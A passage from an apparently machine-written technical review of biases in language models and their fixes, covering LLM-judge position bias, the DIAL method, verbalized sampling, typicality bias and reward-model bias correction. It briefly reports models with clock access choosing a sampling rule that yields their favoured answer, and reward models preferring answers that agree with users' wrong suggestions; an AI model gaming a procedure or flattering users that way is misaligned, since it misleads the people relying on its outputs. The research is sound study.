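The warning raised this score by an average of 9 percentage points, ranging from 0.1 to 19.8 across models. Self-reflection raised it by an average of 25 points. On a second test with longer conversations, the average gain was 21 points for the warning and 19 for self-reflection. Both methods usually worked better than the training methods in the study.

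A model that always tossed a coin to choose between the two people would score 50%. Without any debiasing, six of the seven models scored between 44% and 54%, so their scores are not evidence that they favoured stereotypes overall. A model that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100%, the same as one that always said it could not tell. The gains may therefore include answers that reversed a stereotype with no more evidence than before, but the score alone is not enough to tell how many.

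Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, studied cases where people have good reason to treat groups differently. For example, a synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. Similarly, an employer with a rule against headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups and half of which do not. On the first half, they score a model by

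correct distinctions / all questions that call for one

A model that always answers "both groups equally" scores zero on this half but would be right every time on the other, so the two scores have to be read together. Most earlier tests had only the other half. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

Wang and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods, including prompts that ask a model to correct itself morally, can make models worse at recognising justified distinctions. A prompt may therefore improve a model's score on an ordinary bias test by making the model less likely to mention any difference, even one based on law or fact.

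### Does forbidding a word work?

Banning a word could remove it, lead the model to use a substitute, or make the word more likely by putting it in the prompt. Banning names in model-written stories mostly had the first two effects. OpenAI's instruction against goblins was also a ban, but the company's account includes no measurement of how well it worked.

Even a ban that only removed the forbidden answer would make a model give other answers more often, and one of them could become a new favourite without the model acquiring a new preference. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number up to 100, leaving 22% for all the other numbers. If a ban on 42 shared out its 78% in proportion, every other number's share would be divided by 0.22, so a number with an original share of 11% would rise to 50%.

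The best way to test whether forbidding a word backfires would be to compare a prompt that forbids it, one that mentions it neutrally and one that leaves it out. Lehr and colleagues did something similar with identities, telling models "You are not ChatGPT" to see whether the name alone would make them favour GPT. It did not, and the models often preferred the rival more strongly than before. They evidently took the "not" into account, though a ban on a word may be harder to follow during a long piece of writing.

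### Knowing about a bias and controlling it

Yin and colleagues suggest that models have already learned about common biases but don't use this knowledge unless a prompt brings it up. The authority results fit this explanation. The judge model had the citation in its input, and it could often decide without it by using what it had learned about the subject, such as whether phones die when left on charge. The warning specified which evidence to use. Betley and colleagues' evaluation note is also consistent with this explanation, since it reduced a bias in models' estimates without giving them any new skill.

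The hiring results are different. The models in Japan were explicitly told about the bias and instructed to avoid it, but most of it remained. A CV has no correct score that the model could use in place of its first impression, and the name may already have influenced how it read the candidate's experience. To correct the rating, the model would have to know how much the name had changed it and in which direction. A warning that a bias exists doesn't include this information, and a model that guesses may overcorrect. A judge with a position bias has the same problem when two good answers are nearly tied.

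This explanation is inferred from studies that used different models and tasks. A direct test would use one model and one bias, and vary whether the question has an answer the model already knows. If the explanation is right, a warning about fake citations should help much less when a judge compares two poems than when it compares two factual claims.

A model told in its prompt that it overuses a word or number, such as 7, can easily avoid it in that chat. But an even spread requires different answers across chats, and if every chat begins with the same warning, the model may pick the same replacement each time.

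## What corrects these habits without relying on the model's self-knowledge?

A developer who wants evenly spread random numbers can generate them with an ordinary program, whether or not the model can identify which numbers it favours. Other corrections change how people collect and combine a model's answers, how the model produces them, or how developers train it.

### Let a program make the draw

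Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time from a stated distribution. When the prompt named the bias, the average distance from that distribution was 0.52, the same as for a plain request. Step-by-step reasoning worked best of the eight and lowered the distance to 0.43.

Giving the model a sampling algorithm to follow hardly helped either (0.48), because the algorithm needs a random number. To answer A 70% of the time, a model could pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or less. But GPT-4o usually picks 42, so it would nearly always answer A. The program has to apply the rule as well as supply the number, because models with access to a clock sometimes read the time first and then chose a rule that gave the result they favoured.

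The program needs the right distribution to draw from, which is easy to supply for a die but not for a model imitating survey respondents. Jang and colleagues suggest changing the wording of the survey question and the order of its options in every call. Each version still gets a nearly fixed answer, but different versions can get different answers. This reduced the error against real survey results by 21% without extra calls, though having the model state the percentage for each option worked better.

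### Estimate each judge's position bias

Developers who suspect that order affects an LLM judge can show it every pair in both orders, so the position bonus cancels out. This doubles the number of calls and can leave many ties. Requiring the same winner in both orders would have left Claude Haiku 4.5 with at least 908 ties in the 1,000 pairs of summaries.

*DIAL*, a method from September 2026, instead estimates a position effect for each judge and subtracts it. It gives every chatbot a score and assumes that

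ln[p/(1 − p)] = sᵢ − sⱼ + ab

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers chatbot i's answer to chatbot j's, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the chatbots' scores. b is the judge's position effect, and a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second.

The method can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and always sees the first-named chatbot's answer first. The log-odds for the first-named chatbots are sA − sB + b, sB − sC + b and sC − sA + b. When we add the three together, the scores cancel, leaving 3b. The judge has to make many comparisons, because we estimate the log-odds from how often it prefers each chatbot.

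Removing position bias doesn't make a judge agree with people, so the method also uses some human comparisons. To rank 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone, researchers must estimate 19 independent score differences. If they trust the ranking that the LLM judges share, they only have to estimate how strongly people's preferences follow it. This requires fewer human comparisons, but if the judges' ranking is wrong, collecting more won't correct it. An adaptive version therefore sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each possible weight would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

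The researchers collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. In one test, they used five judges that were sensitive to order and swapped the order in only 5% of the comparisons. A method that ignored order became much less accurate, while *DIAL* remained stable. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using human comparisons alone required at least 800 of them to produce usable scores in every trial. *DIAL* agreed well with human rankings with fewer comparisons.

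The formula gives each judge one position effect for all comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias was about ten times as large on summaries as on MT-Bench, so an estimate from one task may be wrong for another.

### Use the judge's probabilities

A judge's single verdict leaves out how close the decision was. Suppose a judge scores two answers on a scale from 1 to 9. It gives the first answer a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8, and the second a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

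*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's most likely score with averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored answers separately on RewardBench, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The average identified the better answer in about 70% of those ties.

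Asking the judge to reason first often made the scores less accurate, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. With averages, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. However, the smaller models often needed reasoning to name the better of two answers directly. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not apply to models trained to reason. Reading the probabilities does not remove position bias either, and the researchers still averaged over both orders when a judge saw two answers together.

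### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature is a poor way to get more variety in responses to creative requests, as *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains. When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". A higher temperature makes other cities more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely.

Software can discard unlikely tokens, but this only helps if good tokens rank above bad ones. To test this, researchers forced a model to continue with each candidate token, let it finish the text, and had an LLM judge whether the result was valid. Good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so any cutoff either excluded good tokens or admitted bad ones.

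When a cutoff removes good continuations, the losses multiply over a long text. If it keeps 90% of them at each of 50 steps, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the good texts remain possible. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking good tokens first.

### Ask for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gets more variety by changing the prompt. The new prompt asks for five responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution or only from its less likely part. When the researchers asked for one story at a time beginning "Without a goodbye", three example stories all opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and music stopping at a dance.

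They trace the repetition to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. If u(y) is an answer's real quality and p₀(y) its probability in the base model, the reward becomes

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum of preference tuning gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

Suppose two story openings are equally good, and the base model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α/β = 4, tuning raises both shares to the fifth power, and the more common opening's share becomes 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%.

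Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer with the higher probability under a base model (α = 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another). But the answers in a pair could still differ in other ways, such as clarity, which might make an answer both more probable and more helpful.

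Typicality bias also cannot be the whole explanation. According to the formula, the base model's favourite among equally good answers always remains the favourite after tuning. But tuning changed Qwen3-1.7B's favourite number from 17 to 15, and lighthouses were rare in OLMo 3's pretraining text.

The prompt itself works fairly well. In creative writing, it increased a measure of diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times. When a preference-tuned 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote poems, the prompt retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests.

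| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Stating probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The standard prompt reduced quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

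Later work questions whether the probabilities are necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of this gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, because a plain request there scored 76.3%. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods for varying a small set of answers start to produce repeats when a user keeps asking for more.

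The stated probabilities can also be wrong. They were unreliable in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which had models exchange probabilities to solve a task together. But *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they described a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly.

### Correct the reward model

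OpenAI found the reward that favoured goblins and removed it. When an otherwise useful reward model has a bias, developers need a way to remove only the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public ranking, and found that all five had biases related to length, uncertainty, agreement with users, position and writing style.

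Although a reward model usually scores one answer at a time, position can still matter when the question lists several options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how often each reward model scored it highest. For an older model based on DeBERTa, accuracy on maths questions varied across the positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points. That model favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. Preference tuning could therefore teach a chatbot to prefer a position, though the study did not train one to test this.

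To correct a bias, they collected pairs of examples that differed only in the unwanted feature, such as an answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the average internal activity for the two groups gives a direction d, scaled to length 1. The correction removes that direction from the activity h before the model calculates its score:

h − (d · h)d

The correction worked well for uncertainty. Hedging a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction reduced this drop to about zero. It also helped with length, raising the rate at which one of the newer models chose a long correct answer over a wrong one from 56.2% to 75.5%.

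Correcting for position had mixed results. The DeBERTa model's spread on maths questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but one of the newer models stayed at about 7.6. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which other models improved. With the position correction, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction did not remove the reward models' bias towards agreeing with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Reducing this bias also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. Rewards were weakly correlated with how closely an answer resembled a particular model's writing, and Fein and colleagues consider this style bias too complex for the method. Of the biases they studied, it is the closest to overusing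 certain words, so the method may not help much with that habit.

### Change the training data or the objective

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests that varied training data helps. One Olmo 3 model lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning from just two other models. A second round of fine-tuning, on data from more sources, typically recovered 40% of the loss. That round differed in other ways too, so the variety of sources may not be the only reason. Preference tuning later removed much of the recovered diversity.

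Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while the fully tuned models won more than 97% of comparisons.

The paper concludes that changes after training cannot solve the problem on their own, because switching off written reasoning did not restore diversity. But it did not test verbalized sampling, which recovered much of the lost variety in Tülu 3's poems.

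Developers can also undo part of the tuning. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added only a fraction of the difference to the base model. The smaller the fraction, the closer the answers were to the requested distribution. Such a model would presumably be worse at following other instructions.

Some researchers change how preference tuning selects its examples. DivPO, described in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), keeps good but rare answers. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand, and reports that this preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on maths and code. That result does not show whether the same training would vary the names in a story.

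### What each method requires

| Method | What developers must know first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging in both orders | Only that order might matter | Twice as many calls, and ties |
| *DIAL* | The order of each comparison, and some human preferences | Many judgments, and human labels |
| Averaging a judge's scores | Nothing about the habit | Access to token probabilities |
| Random draws by a program | The intended distribution | Almost none |
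| Verbalized sampling | That many answers are acceptable | Longer replies, sometimes of lower quality |
| Correcting a reward model | The bias, with paired examples of it | Access to the model's internals, and new training for the chatbot |
| Changing the training | Which habit to reduce, and which stage strengthens it | Retraining, and perhaps lower quality |

None of these methods identifies a habit that nobody suspects, so developers still need an automated search or counts of what the model writes.
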